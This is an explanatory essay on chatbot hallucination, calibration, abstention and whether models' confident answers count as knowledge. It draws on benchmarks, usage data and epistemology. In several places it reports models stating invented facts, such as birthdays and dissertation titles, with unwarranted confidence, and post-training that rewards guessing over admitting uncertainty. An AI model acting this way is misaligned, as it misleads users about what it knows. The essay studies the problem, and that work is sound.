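# Do chatbots' confident answers reflect knowledge? Hallucination, calibration and saying "I don't know"

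## Knowing, guessing and making things up: the basic distinctions

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical model of text fitted to an enormous body of writing. A chatbot will answer nearly anything, usually in the same confident tone, and some of what it says is false. Most people now call these false statements hallucinations. Researchers disagree about what they imply for everything else a chatbot writes. They dispute whether the confident answers that turn out right reflect knowledge, whether a system that predicts text can know anything at all, how far training leads models to guess, and whether the main fault is that models don't express doubt when they have grounds for it.

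*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short questions with one indisputable answer each. It illustrates the grading with the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer "Wout Weghorst" is graded "correct", and "Virgil van Dijk", the Dutch captain, is graded "incorrect". A reply that names Weghorst and then adds "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is also "incorrect", because a reply must not contradict the reference answer, even with a hedge. "I don't know the answer to that question" is graded "not attempted".

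SimpleQA scores the unhedged "van Dijk" and the hedged "van Dijk" alike, as errors. But the hedge gives readers a reason to check, while the unhedged answer looks exactly like a correct one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) therefore reserves "hallucination" for confident errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same distinction. Kim and colleagues count a reply as confident whenever it contains no explicit sign of doubt, so a bare name is enough.

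A chatbot is honest about its uncertainty when it expresses doubt where it is more likely to be wrong. If it attached "I am not totally sure" to every answer, including the right ones, it would never hallucinate in this narrow sense, but its warnings would be worthless. It can also express doubt by giving a vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date.

Abstention, or declining to answer, avoids error but gives up the chance of being right. SimpleQA also counts a reply that tells the user to browse the internet as "not attempted". This is a canned non-answer, a stock reply that avoids the question, and people often give such replies too. Unlike "I don't know", a canned non-answer leaves the listener unable to tell whether the speaker has the answer.

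A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. A model might produce "Wout Weghorst" because its training text included many reports of the match, or because Weghorst was one of a handful of plausible Dutch names. The reply would be identical in both cases, so telling knowledge from a lucky guess takes more than one reply. It also helps to know how a chatbot produces a reply.

### Where the answers come from

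Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model until it predicts well how a large body of text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting base model is a probability distribution over text. Given any opening, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The model may put nearly all the probability on one date for a famous person's birthday, but spread it over dozens for an obscure person's.

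Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. People or other models rate its answers, or a program checks them against a known solution, and further training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. Much of this grading gives no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Many chatbots can also search the web and compose an answer from the pages they find. Search lets a chatbot answer more questions correctly, but a correct answer may then come entirely from the page rather than the model, and tests that check only the final answer can't show which was the source. Yona and colleagues concentrate on models without search partly for this reason, and Kim and colleagues ran their experiments without it.

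The chatbot displays each token it draws but not the token's probability, so a date that had a 3% chance of being drawn looks the same on the screen as one that had a 99% chance. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. Any one of those replies could pass for a fact the model knew, but the differences between them show that it was guessing. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, in the format of a real one and with the wrong year.

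A model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and only indirectly to facts. "Weghorst", "It was Wout Weghorst" and "Weghorst, twice" split the probability although they make the same claim, and a well-formed sentence can be a likely string whether or not it is true. Phrases such as "I think" are also strings of words, and the model learns when to produce them from its training text. Yona and colleagues point out that base models seldom express doubt because they learned from web text with an authoritative tone. Unless later training connects the two, the words "I'm not sure" need not reflect a spread-out probability distribution.

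Researchers therefore distinguish between stated and internal confidence. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's answer, in words or as a number. Internal confidence is estimated from the model's token probabilities, its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes), or the agreement among repeated answers. Wei and colleagues measured both. They asked models for a best guess with a percentage, and separately put each question to a model 100 times and counted how often its most common answer came up. The two measures can differ, and even when they agree the answer may be false. If a model names van Dijk in 95 out of 100 attempts and states "95%", its stated confidence matches its internal confidence, but its answer to the football question is still wrong.

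### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Once every answer carries a confidence number, one can ask how good the numbers are. The word "good" covers two separate properties.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% should be right, just as it should rain on 70% of the days with a forecast 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Psychologists draw the same distinction when they study how well people judge their own performance, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on models' self-assessment, uses their term for discrimination, "metacognitive sensitivity". A common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues,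 2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5 on average, and giving every right answer higher confidence than every wrong one gives 1.

The Brier score combines the two properties in one number. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer, expressed as a fraction, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better.

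Imagine three models that answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right.

Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer. The gap between its confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.1 on its 60 right answers and 0.9 on its 40 wrong ones. The squared gaps add up to 60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 = 33, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.33.

Model B gives 60% confidence every time. The sum is 60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36 = 24, for a score of 0.24. B is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of its answers are correct, but it has no discrimination. Yona and colleagues also use a constant 60% to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination.

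Model C assigns 95% confidence to its answers on 60 of the questions and gets 57 (95%) right. It assigns 7.5% to the other 40 and gets 3 (7.5%) right. It is therefore as well calibrated as B, but its confidence also separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones, which B's does not. Its Brier score is about 0.056.

Now let each model decline whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
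|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 90% on all | 60% on all | 95% on 60, 7.5% on 40 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Declining below 50%: right / wrong answers given | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 57 / 3 |
| Declining below 80%: right / wrong answers given | 60 / 40 | 0 / 0 | 57 / 3 |

At a cut-off of 50%, B answers every question, because its confidence is always 60%. It gives 40 wrong answers, as many as the overconfident A, so being well calibrated doesn't reduce its errors. C gives only 3 wrong answers, but it declines 40 questions, 3 of which it would have answered correctly. At a cut-off of 80%, B answers nothing, which removes its errors but also its 60 right answers.

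The right cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. Under the rule in *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026), a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, so answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is at least t. A cut-off of 50% suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 80% suits a user for whom it does four times as much harm. At 80%, A's overconfidence does harm that didn't show at the lower cut-off. The user gets no answers from B, but gets 40 wrong answers out of 100 from A, whose stated confidence implied only 10.

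Model B's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is what a forecaster who knew only the overall success rate would score. Model A overstates its accuracy by 0.3, which adds 0.3² = 0.09. Model C separates its strong answers from its weak ones, which lowers its score by about 0.184. A fall in the Brier score can thus come from better calibration or from better sorting, and Terven and colleagues warn against crediting calibration alone. Measures that isolate one of these properties miss the other. B would get a perfect score on average calibration error. On a pure ranking measure, C would score just as well if it had said 99% and 98% instead of 95% and 7.5%, though nobody could then act on the numbers without adjusting them.

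The two faults are not equally serious for the question of knowledge. Anyone with a set of questions and their correct answers can find that A is right only 60% of the time when it says 90%, and turn A into B by relabelling the 90% as 60%. Relabelling can't turn B into C, because B's confidence numbers don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Something else about the model would have to differ between the two, and experiments are needed to find out whether real models have such a signal.

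There is reason to expect base models to be at least partly calibrated. Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each piece of real text. If the model systematically put too much probability on the statements it favours, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so a well-trained base model should have little of this kind of miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues make this argument formally and reprint two charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely tracked its accuracy, but they tracked it less well after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and multiple choice is the easiest case because the whole answer is a single letter whose probability can be read directly. Still, the charts show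 that a model with well-calibrated probabilities can become less well calibrated at the next stage of training.

### Two disputed words

Computer scientists used the word "hallucination" long before chatbots, and not always for errors. *Why "Hallucination"?* (Pearson, 2024) traces it to a 1982 report by John Tait on FRUMP, a text-skimming program that would find the story it expected in a text regardless of what the text said. Tait thought such a program would probably do better to abstain, producing no analysis and indicating that it couldn't process the text. In image processing the word was neutral. Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis used it for generating clean fingerprint patterns from random input, and around 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for all the pixels their program added to sharpen a blurred face, including the accurate ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy revived this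 sense in December 2023, when he remarked that hallucination is, in a way, all that language models do, and that people apply the word only when the output is false. Used this way, the word describes how a model produces every answer, so it can't distinguish the Weghorst reply from the van Dijk one.

The sense of "hallucination" now applied to chatbots developed from its use in machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning then changed. In work on automatic summaries, it came to mean any passage that the source document didn't support, even a true one. When models began answering from memory, without a source document, it widened to include fluent content that is factually wrong. These definitions can still conflict. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes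 lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no address. A summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination, while a researcher who studies factual questions may call it correct. The paper proposes that test designers should state what they take as the truth, and count any claim that is false by that standard as a hallucination.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, quote Merriam-Webster's definition of a hallucination as a "plausible but false or misleading response", which is wide enough to cover nearly any mistake. Mike Caulfield, who writes on checking online information, thinks the term first meant things made up out of nothing and became nearly worthless as people stretched it to every error and imperfect summary. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong,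 or have you just failed to iterate it?*, quotes this complaint and agrees. The example was a Google search assistant that sometimes gave a wrong account of a photograph because it had correctly summarised web pages that were wrong. Willison had met the same objection in December 2024, after using the word for a Google overview that described a non-existent film, *Encanto 2*, with details from a fan-fiction site. Willison conceded that this was not a classic hallucination, since the model had relayed what it was given, but still applied the word to the search system as a whole, which had given users false information.

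This loose usage makes research claims harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. All but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own paper had done so. A claim that a method "cuts hallucinations by 40%" may therefore mean fewer errors of any kind, fewer unsupported sentences or fewer falsehoods stated without a caveat. The last could fall simply because the model hedged more.

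Others would drop the word "hallucination". In medicine it means perceiving something that isn't there, and a chatbot answering a question about football perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for a more exact metaphor. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for a false account that fills a gap in memory, given without intent to deceive, and doctors know it best from patients with brain damage. It fits the invented birthday fairly well. Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, favour the term partly because it is less condemning and allows for the idea that some of this output has value. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026) limits the comparison to observable behaviour, the filling of gaps with something coherent, and doesn't extend it to the underlying mechanism.

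Researchers also define the newer word, "confabulation", in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Kim and colleagues use the same word for an error that persists however one rephrases the question or adjusts the sampling. They call an error that some neutral rewording or repeat attempt corrects a "semantic illusion", after the people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. The wrong sotorasib answer is therefore a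 confabulation by the first definition but a semantic illusion by Kim's, because the model sometimes answers correctly. Both definitions classify errors by how they arise, whereas the narrow sense of "hallucination", a plausible falsehood given as fact without a warning, depends on what the reader sees.

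## The case that most confident answers reflect knowledge

When asked which enzyme a drug blocks, when two countries signed a minor treaty or how a heat pump works in freezing weather, a chatbot will name an enzyme, a date or a mechanism. Anyone with a good reference book can find out whether such an answer is wrong. If one system gives specific answers about law, botany and football, and they keep proving correct when checked, the simplest explanation is that it has the information. People often answer such questions with a stock phrase like "it depends" or "you'd have to ask a professional", which can't be wrong because it doesn't commit them to an answer, and so gives no evidence that they know one.

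As a challenge to sceptics, the blogger Scott Alexander invited readers of Astral Codex Ten, in *AMA (Ask Machines Anything)*, to send in questions that were too hard to answer with a quick Google search but within human knowledge. He promised to show the first answer Claude Opus 4.6 gave, rather than the best of several. One reader wanted five books for a bachelor's thesis on Finnish parties' views of technology. The reader replied that the books seemed to exist, but that Claude had credited some committee reports to named editors and apparently misdated an article by a year. Another reader asked about the origins of Proto-Semitic, the ancestor of Arabic and Hebrew, and called the answer a "ridiculous overclaim". Claude had presented two studies, one of which used a disputed method, as converging evidence from several disciplines. A third, who studies planets outside the solar system, asked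 whether a giant planet's elongated orbit might be a sign that it is really a pair of planets. Claude instead answered a question about pairs of stars and, after a correction, one about how the two planets orbit each other.

Readers could find these faults because the answers were specific. But Alexander had also told Claude to search the web whenever it might hallucinate, so the answers don't show how much the model itself had stored.

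The contrast also mixes up knowing an answer with being willing to give one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Alexander recalls guessing freely on multiple-choice tests at school but never on short-answer questions, where a wild guess would have looked foolish. A chatbot doesn't risk embarrassment. One commenter there added that an AI that told everyone it had no idea wouldn't be worth the electricity it used, and that people are under pressure to answer each other too. So neither a person's "it depends" nor a chatbot's specific date shows whether the speaker knows the answer. The case for chatbots' knowledge has to rest on how often their specific answers are right.

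### High accuracy is hard to reach by luck

A blind guess at someone's birthday is right about 1 time in 365. Someone who guesses 1,000 birthdays should get about three right, and the chance of getting 20 or more is below one in ten billion. A model that gets 300 of the 1,000 right must have stored a lot of information about birthdays, even though most of its answers are wrong. Names are even harder to guess than birthdays when the question is open-ended. Alexander estimates that answering "John Smith" whenever a name is unknown would be right about once in 10,000 questions.

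A standard correction removes the share of right answers that guessing would produce. Suppose a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, succeeding with probability *c*. Its accuracy *a* is then the part it knows plus the lucky part of what it doesn't know:

*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

Solving for *k* gives

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

or accuracy minus chance, divided by one minus chance. A model with 70% accuracy on questions with four options gets (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. On this reckoning it knew 60 of every 100 answers and guessed at 40, and 10 of the guesses came out right. The same 70% means different things on different kinds of question.

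| Kind of question | Chance of a lucky hit | Accuracy | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Four options | 25% | 70% | 60% |
| Birthday | 0.27% | 70% | 69.9% |
| Open-ended name | 0.01% | 70% | just under 70% |

For birthdays and names the correction hardly matters, and almost every right answer must come from stored information.

One objection is that nobody guesses blindly, because some answers are more common than others and questions contain cues. Alexander puts the chance that Thomas Edison is the answer to a "who invented" question in American history at 10%, a thousand times the chance for "John Smith". A guesser can tell the scorer's nationality and the tournament from the football question about the Dutch goal against Argentina. Someone who knew the 26-man squad would have a 1 in 26 chance of guessing the scorer, and someone who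 also knew which players were forwards would have about a 1 in 7 chance.

The formula can account for this if *c* is the success rate of a well-informed guesser. If that rate is 1 in 7, a 70% score on such questions still corrects to 65%. The guesser also needs to know the squad, which is itself stored information. But the objection does show that this information may be less specific than the answer suggests, since it's possible to know who the Dutch forwards were without knowing who scored.

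On a badly built test, a model can score well without knowledge if it favours the most common answer. *Who believes more myths about humans*, a blog post from ChatGPT's early days, reports that the chatbot correctly classified 85% of 48 popular beliefs about psychology as true or false, against 50% for final-year psychology students. Correcting for guessing, with *c* at 50%, lowers the chatbot's score to 70%. But the researchers who compiled the list chose the statements because they were myths, so answering "false" every time would have scored 100%. This test can't distinguish a model that recognises myths from one that tends to say "false". Open questions with thousands of different answers are much better evidence, because no single habit of answering helps with more than a few of them.

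The argument from chance is strong, but it supports less than the view claims. A model that gets 300 out of 1,000 birthdays right does far better than luck would explain, but if it answered every question without hedging, 700 of its confident answers were false. For *most* confident answers to reflect knowledge, more than half of them must be right for some reason other than luck, and whether they are depends heavily on the questions.

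### Test questions and everyday questions

The claim that most confident answers reflect knowledge did not hold for most models on one test. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions on law, health, software and other fields to 36 models without web access, and only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Defenders of the claim can reply that the researchers deliberately chose hard questions.

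An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, aiming at facts that only an expert in the field would know. The researchers then tried each question on models from many leading laboratories and used the results to make sure the final set was hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (the answer is 24.8). Another asks which type of error the programming language JavaScript produces when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property.

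Selecting questions that models tend to get wrong raises the measured error rate. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. To make the test hard, the test maker keeps all 100 questions the model missed but only 50 of those it got right. The same model now gets 100 of 150 questions wrong, an error rate of 67%, compared with 10% on the original pool. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their grouping of models by reliability applies to question sets of a different difficulty.

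A benchmark's error rate is a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use, and for easy, well-documented facts it is probably much too high. But everyday questions aren't necessarily easy. People seldom ask what they already know, and a lawyer or an engineer may well need facts that only an expert would know. Partly for this reason, Jackson and colleagues chose fields that together account for 44% of American wages.

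Test makers also remove difficulties found in users' questions. Jackson and colleagues' agent, for example, revised the question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which has many possible answers. The final version specifies a Privy Council case decided in 2020. A user might easily type the first version, and a model would then have to work out which case the user meant, or ask. Everyday questions can also rest on false assumptions or concern last week's news. We can conclude from the selection argument that the benchmark figure doesn't carry over to daily use, but not what the right figure is.

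### What people ask chatbots

Only some chatbot use consists of factual questions. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 1.1 million messages from individual accounts. They classed 49% as "asking", meaning that the user wanted information or advice, 40% as "doing", such as drafting an email, and 11% as "expressing", meaning that the user made no request.

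The "Asking" category includes both "Who was president after Lincoln?" and questions about what to look for in a health plan, but only the first has a single right answer. The researchers' division by topic separates these two kinds of question better. "Seeking information" means asking for facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon, while "practical guidance" means advice fitted to the person, such as a training plan for that marathon.

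OpenAI has since published figures on ChatGPT use up to September 2026. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) found in these files that practical guidance was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and programming, mathematics and data analysis together 4.6%. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* that about one message in five sought information. The figures leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns in *Signals individual data* (2026) that they probably understate business and technical use.

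By these figures, most requests have no single right answer. A cover letter or a picture can be better or worse but hardly true or false, and many training plans would suit the same runner. Even the "seeking information" category includes recipes and products to buy. Calculations and some requests for tutoring do have right answers, but there are far too few of them to make such requests the majority. Short factual questions like those in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are therefore a minority of what people ask.

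This weakens benchmarks as evidence against the view, but it also makes the view harder to confirm. Advice contains factual claims. A training plan may state how fast a beginner can safely add distance, and a letter to a landlord may cite a law. Nobody has an answer key for these claims, and a reader who asked for a plan or a letter may not notice there are claims to check.

The answers to many questions also depend on facts about the person asking. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of American adults shared with researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. Of the conversations that touched on politics, government or law, 53% concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. A model could have the whole tax code stored and still give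 the wrong answer because the user didn't mention a second job. Saying "it depends" and asking about a second job would then be more useful than giving a specific figure.

The same project's findings cast doubt on a common reason for trusting chatbots, that their answers keep turning out right in daily use. Users asked for evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. Some may have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, but the lack of a challenge doesn't show that an answer was checked and found correct. Answers that are specific enough to check are of little use as evidence if people don't check them.

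### What would make a right answer knowledge

Even if a chatbot's answer is true and comes from stored information, philosophers disagree about whether it counts as knowledge, because they disagree about what knowledge requires.

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, is the theory of knowledge most favourable to chatbots. On this theory, a true belief is knowledge if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs, such as good eyesight in daylight, even if the believer can't explain why the process works. If we treat a model's answers as beliefs, a high score on a fair sample of questions is direct evidence that a reliable process produced them.

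It is hard to say which process produced a given answer. When a chatbot gives Marie Curie's birthday, one could describe the process as answering questions, recalling dates, or recalling the birthdays of very famous people. These have different success rates, and the last is probably close to perfect. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai, it was also answering a question and producing a date. Only a narrow description, such as "recalling the birthdays of people who seldom appear in the training text", shows how unreliable it was. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It arises for people too, but a person's success rates rarely differ so much on questions that look so alike.

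Other philosophers, such as Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard, have held that knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. A correct belief about the time fails this test if it comes from a stopped clock, since looking a minute later would have produced a false belief. For a chatbot, the natural tests are to draw another answer from the same probabilities and to reword the question. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin", but names Hamburg when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". Its first answer was true but not safe, and the same applies to the correct protein variant for sotorasib from a model that sometimes named the wrong one.

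Safety can be judged for a single answer, which is difficult with reliabilism, and researchers can test for it by repeating and rewording the question. But agreement alone isn't enough, since a model can keep repeating a wrong answer. If the correct answer is Weghorst, and the model names van Dijk in 95 of 100 attempts and Weghorst in the other five, those five right answers could very easily have been wrong.

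Many accounts of knowledge also require belief, and it isn't obvious that a language model believes anything. Fierro and colleagues propose that a model believes a statement if it gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. To believe that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a model must favor "Berlin" over "Hamburg" and "Munich", and it isn't enough for "Berlin" to be a likely string of words. Their strictest definition also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that conflicts with it.

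In one test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore didn't know that platypuses are mammals by the strict definition, but it did by two looser ones. It met the first because, when asked to explain step by step, it gave a correct justification that treated the platypus as an exception. The second requires only probable success on relevant questions, and the model's belief that mammals don't lay eggs leads to correct predictions nearly all the time.

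The strict standard seems too strict. Many people who know what a platypus is would say no if asked whether mammals lay eggs, and nobody believes everything that follows from what they believe. If this kind of inconsistency rules out knowledge, it also rules out much of what people know. Fierro and colleagues reject the opposite extreme, counting whatever a model asserts as part of its knowledge, because it erases the difference between knowing something and merely saying it.

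A survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and a third computer scientists, shows how much the definition of knowledge matters. When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. The share saying yes rose to 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists when the question was whether models could know things in theory. Few respondents in either group thought that only humans can know things.

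The most widely supported definition required intellectual virtue, meaning that the belief must come from aiming at the truth. Among the philosophers, 62% agreed with it, as did 57% of the computer scientists. It is among the hardest definitions for a chatbot to meet, and critics who think language models are indifferent to truth would say no chatbot can meet it. Fierro and colleagues suggest that researchers might make progress by looking inside a model to see whether it recalled a fact or guessed.

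### A good average and a single answer

Someone who accepts reliabilism or a safety condition on knowledge can reasonably hold that chatbots know many things, and that most of their confident answers on common, well-documented subjects reflect knowledge. But readers can go wrong if they assume that a particular answer reflects knowledge because most do.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions in the same confident tone. For 900 of them, the facts appear often in its training text, and it gets 99% right. The other 100 are about obscure people and places, and it gets 5% right. A reader who knows only that its overall accuracy is about 90% would give every answer a 90% chance of being true, but its answers about obscure people and places are wrong 95% of the time.

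Someone who holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery can be almost certain that it will lose, but many philosophers deny that the holder knows this before the draw, because the ticket could easily have been the winner. If a high probability isn't enough for knowledge there, a 90% record isn't enough to make each of a chatbot's true answers knowledge. The five right answers about obscure subjects count towards the good average. But if the chatbot only guessed the right names, each of the five could easily have been wrong, and a reliabilist who judged obscure questions separately wouldn't call them knowledge either.

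## The case that fluent answers are not knowledge

Some critics would say that chatbots know nothing even if they answered nearly every question correctly. On this view, a chatbot's true sentences are correct only because of what other people know, just as an actor playing a doctor can give correct medical advice because the scriptwriter consulted a real doctor. The best-known version of the argument starts from a definition by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

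Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986, published as a short book in 2005) distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. Liars have to keep track of the truth because they want the listener to believe something they think is false, while bullshitters pay no attention to whether what they say is true. A student who talks in class about a novel they haven't read may happen to say something true, but doesn't much mind either way. In the passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt points out that bullshit need not be false. It misleads people about what the speaker is doing, as when the student seems to be discussing the novel but is really trying to get through the class.

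The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to chatbots in 2024. They argue that a chatbot without intentions doesn't intend to state truths, and that any intentions it does have come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing, human-like text. Either way, they conclude, it produces text without concern for truth, which they call soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They think chatbots may produce that too, but only on disputed assumptions about minds. They admit that a rock also lacks concern for truth, but reply that a rock doesn't produce text that looks like assertions.

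*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a plain-language version of the argument in Scientific American, argues that a chatbot is bullshitting "even when it says true things". It contrasts chatbots with Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a dagger that isn't there. A chatbot's false answers aren't a failure of its normal process, because it produces true answers the same way, by predicting likely words without checking whether they are true. By this argument, its true answers are no more knowledge than its false ones.

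Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of text generation. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph, in which each point is a token, each link has a probability, and an answer is one path. True and false continuations both come from the same distribution. People forming a judgement, by contrast, check claims against evidence, notice their own doubts and sometimes decline to judge. They call it "epistemia" when plausible wording replaces this process. A traditional search engine returned documents for the user to compare, whereas a chatbot returns a finished answer, so the user feels they know something without having judged anything.

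Someone who looks up a melting point in a handbook doesn't judge whether it is right either, but a chemist and an editor already have. Nobody has done this for some of a chatbot's sentences. The people who wrote its training text judged their own claims, but a model can produce a claim that none of them made, such as the invented titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Epistemia is a real worry in cases like that, and much less of one when a model repeats what many careful writers agree on. The concept doesn't distinguish between the two, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate. This means that no evidence about accuracy can count against the concept, and that it can't help a user decide which answers to doubt.

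*Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a reply to the paper, calls it "a sound warning built on the wrong comparison". In that comparison, Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgement into seven stages and look for a counterpart to each in the model. They match the human ability to monitor errors and gauge confidence with "forced confidence and hallucination", which assumes what they need to show. They add that people can refrain from judging while models must predict, but a model that has to produce some token can still produce "I don't know". Experiments are needed to find out whether those words reflect anything inside the model.

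The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of neural networks, blames the way they store information. He has argued since *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that they keep no separate record for each individual in which to store and look up facts. They can therefore attribute to one person features that are common among similar people. One of his examples in 2025 was the actor Harry Shearer, a Los Angeles native who is well known for playing an English rock musician and whom ChatGPT had called British. Marcus wants systems with an explicit model of the world that they can update, so his objection is to present designs, and he leaves open whether another kind of machine could know things. Unlike the other versions of this view, his also predicts that a model's answers about a fact should be unstable if it has no record of that fact.

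### One process for true and false answers

The shared-process argument looks much weaker when applied to people. Human memory also produces true and false recollections by one process, yet we still say that drivers who remember where they parked know where the car is. Similarly, Macbeth sees real objects and hallucinated daggers with the same faculty. Hicks and colleagues grant that his vision is nearly always reliable, and that reliability makes it a source of knowledge.

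The process is "the same" in that the model always draws tokens by the same rule, but the probabilities may be far more concentrated for Marie Curie's birthday than for Kalai's. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that drawing a token doesn't distinguish truth from falsehood, but something else in the model might.

Critics have a better reply, that a memory is connected to the thing remembered. The driver recalls the third floor of the car park because they parked there. A model's probabilities depend on what people wrote, so if enough people wrote something false, the probabilities will favour it. Hicks and colleagues accept that chatbots can be right more often than chance, because human writers are, but they regard this as incidental.

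A base model's confidence reflects what its texts say, whether or not they are correct, but the same is true of much of what people believe. Hardly anyone has checked Marie Curie's birthday. We know it from books, and someone whose books gave the wrong date would be just as confident of that date. A person can, at least in principle, look at the register of births, whereas a model answering from memory can't, and a model with web search can check only what is online. I expect this difference to matter most for claims that many people repeat and few have checked. It gives little reason to treat a model's answer about a well-documented fact differently from a well-read person's.

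### Belief, justification and the aim of truth

Critics often move between saying that models have no beliefs, that they have no justification for their answers, and that they don't aim at truth. One can accept any of these and reject the others.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model has no mechanism for forming, holding or revising beliefs. If a belief requires felt conviction, no pattern of answers could disprove their claim. Many philosophers instead take a belief to be a stored state that guides behaviour across many situations. Someone who believes that the shop shuts at five will hurry at half past four and tell a neighbour not to bother going at six. By that standard, the small Llama model that gave inconsistent answers about platypuses had something like a belief, but a patchy one. A complete lack of beliefs would also matter less than critics suggest. A chatbot without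 beliefs would know nothing, but readers could still gain knowledge from it on subjects where it was dependable, as they do from an encyclopedia.

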